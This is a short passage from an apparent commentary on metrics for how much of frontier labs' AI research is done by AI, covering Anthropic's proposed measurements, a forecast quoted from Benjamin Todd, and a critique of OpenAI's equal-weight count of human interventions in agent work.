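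Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people lead it now.

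OpenAI's count of interventions comes closest to measuring who makes the decisions, but every intervention counts equally. Correcting a file path counts as one intervention, and so does telling an agent that it is testing the wrong hypothesis. If agents stopped needing minor corrections like the first, the count could fall sharply even if people still chose every hypothesis.
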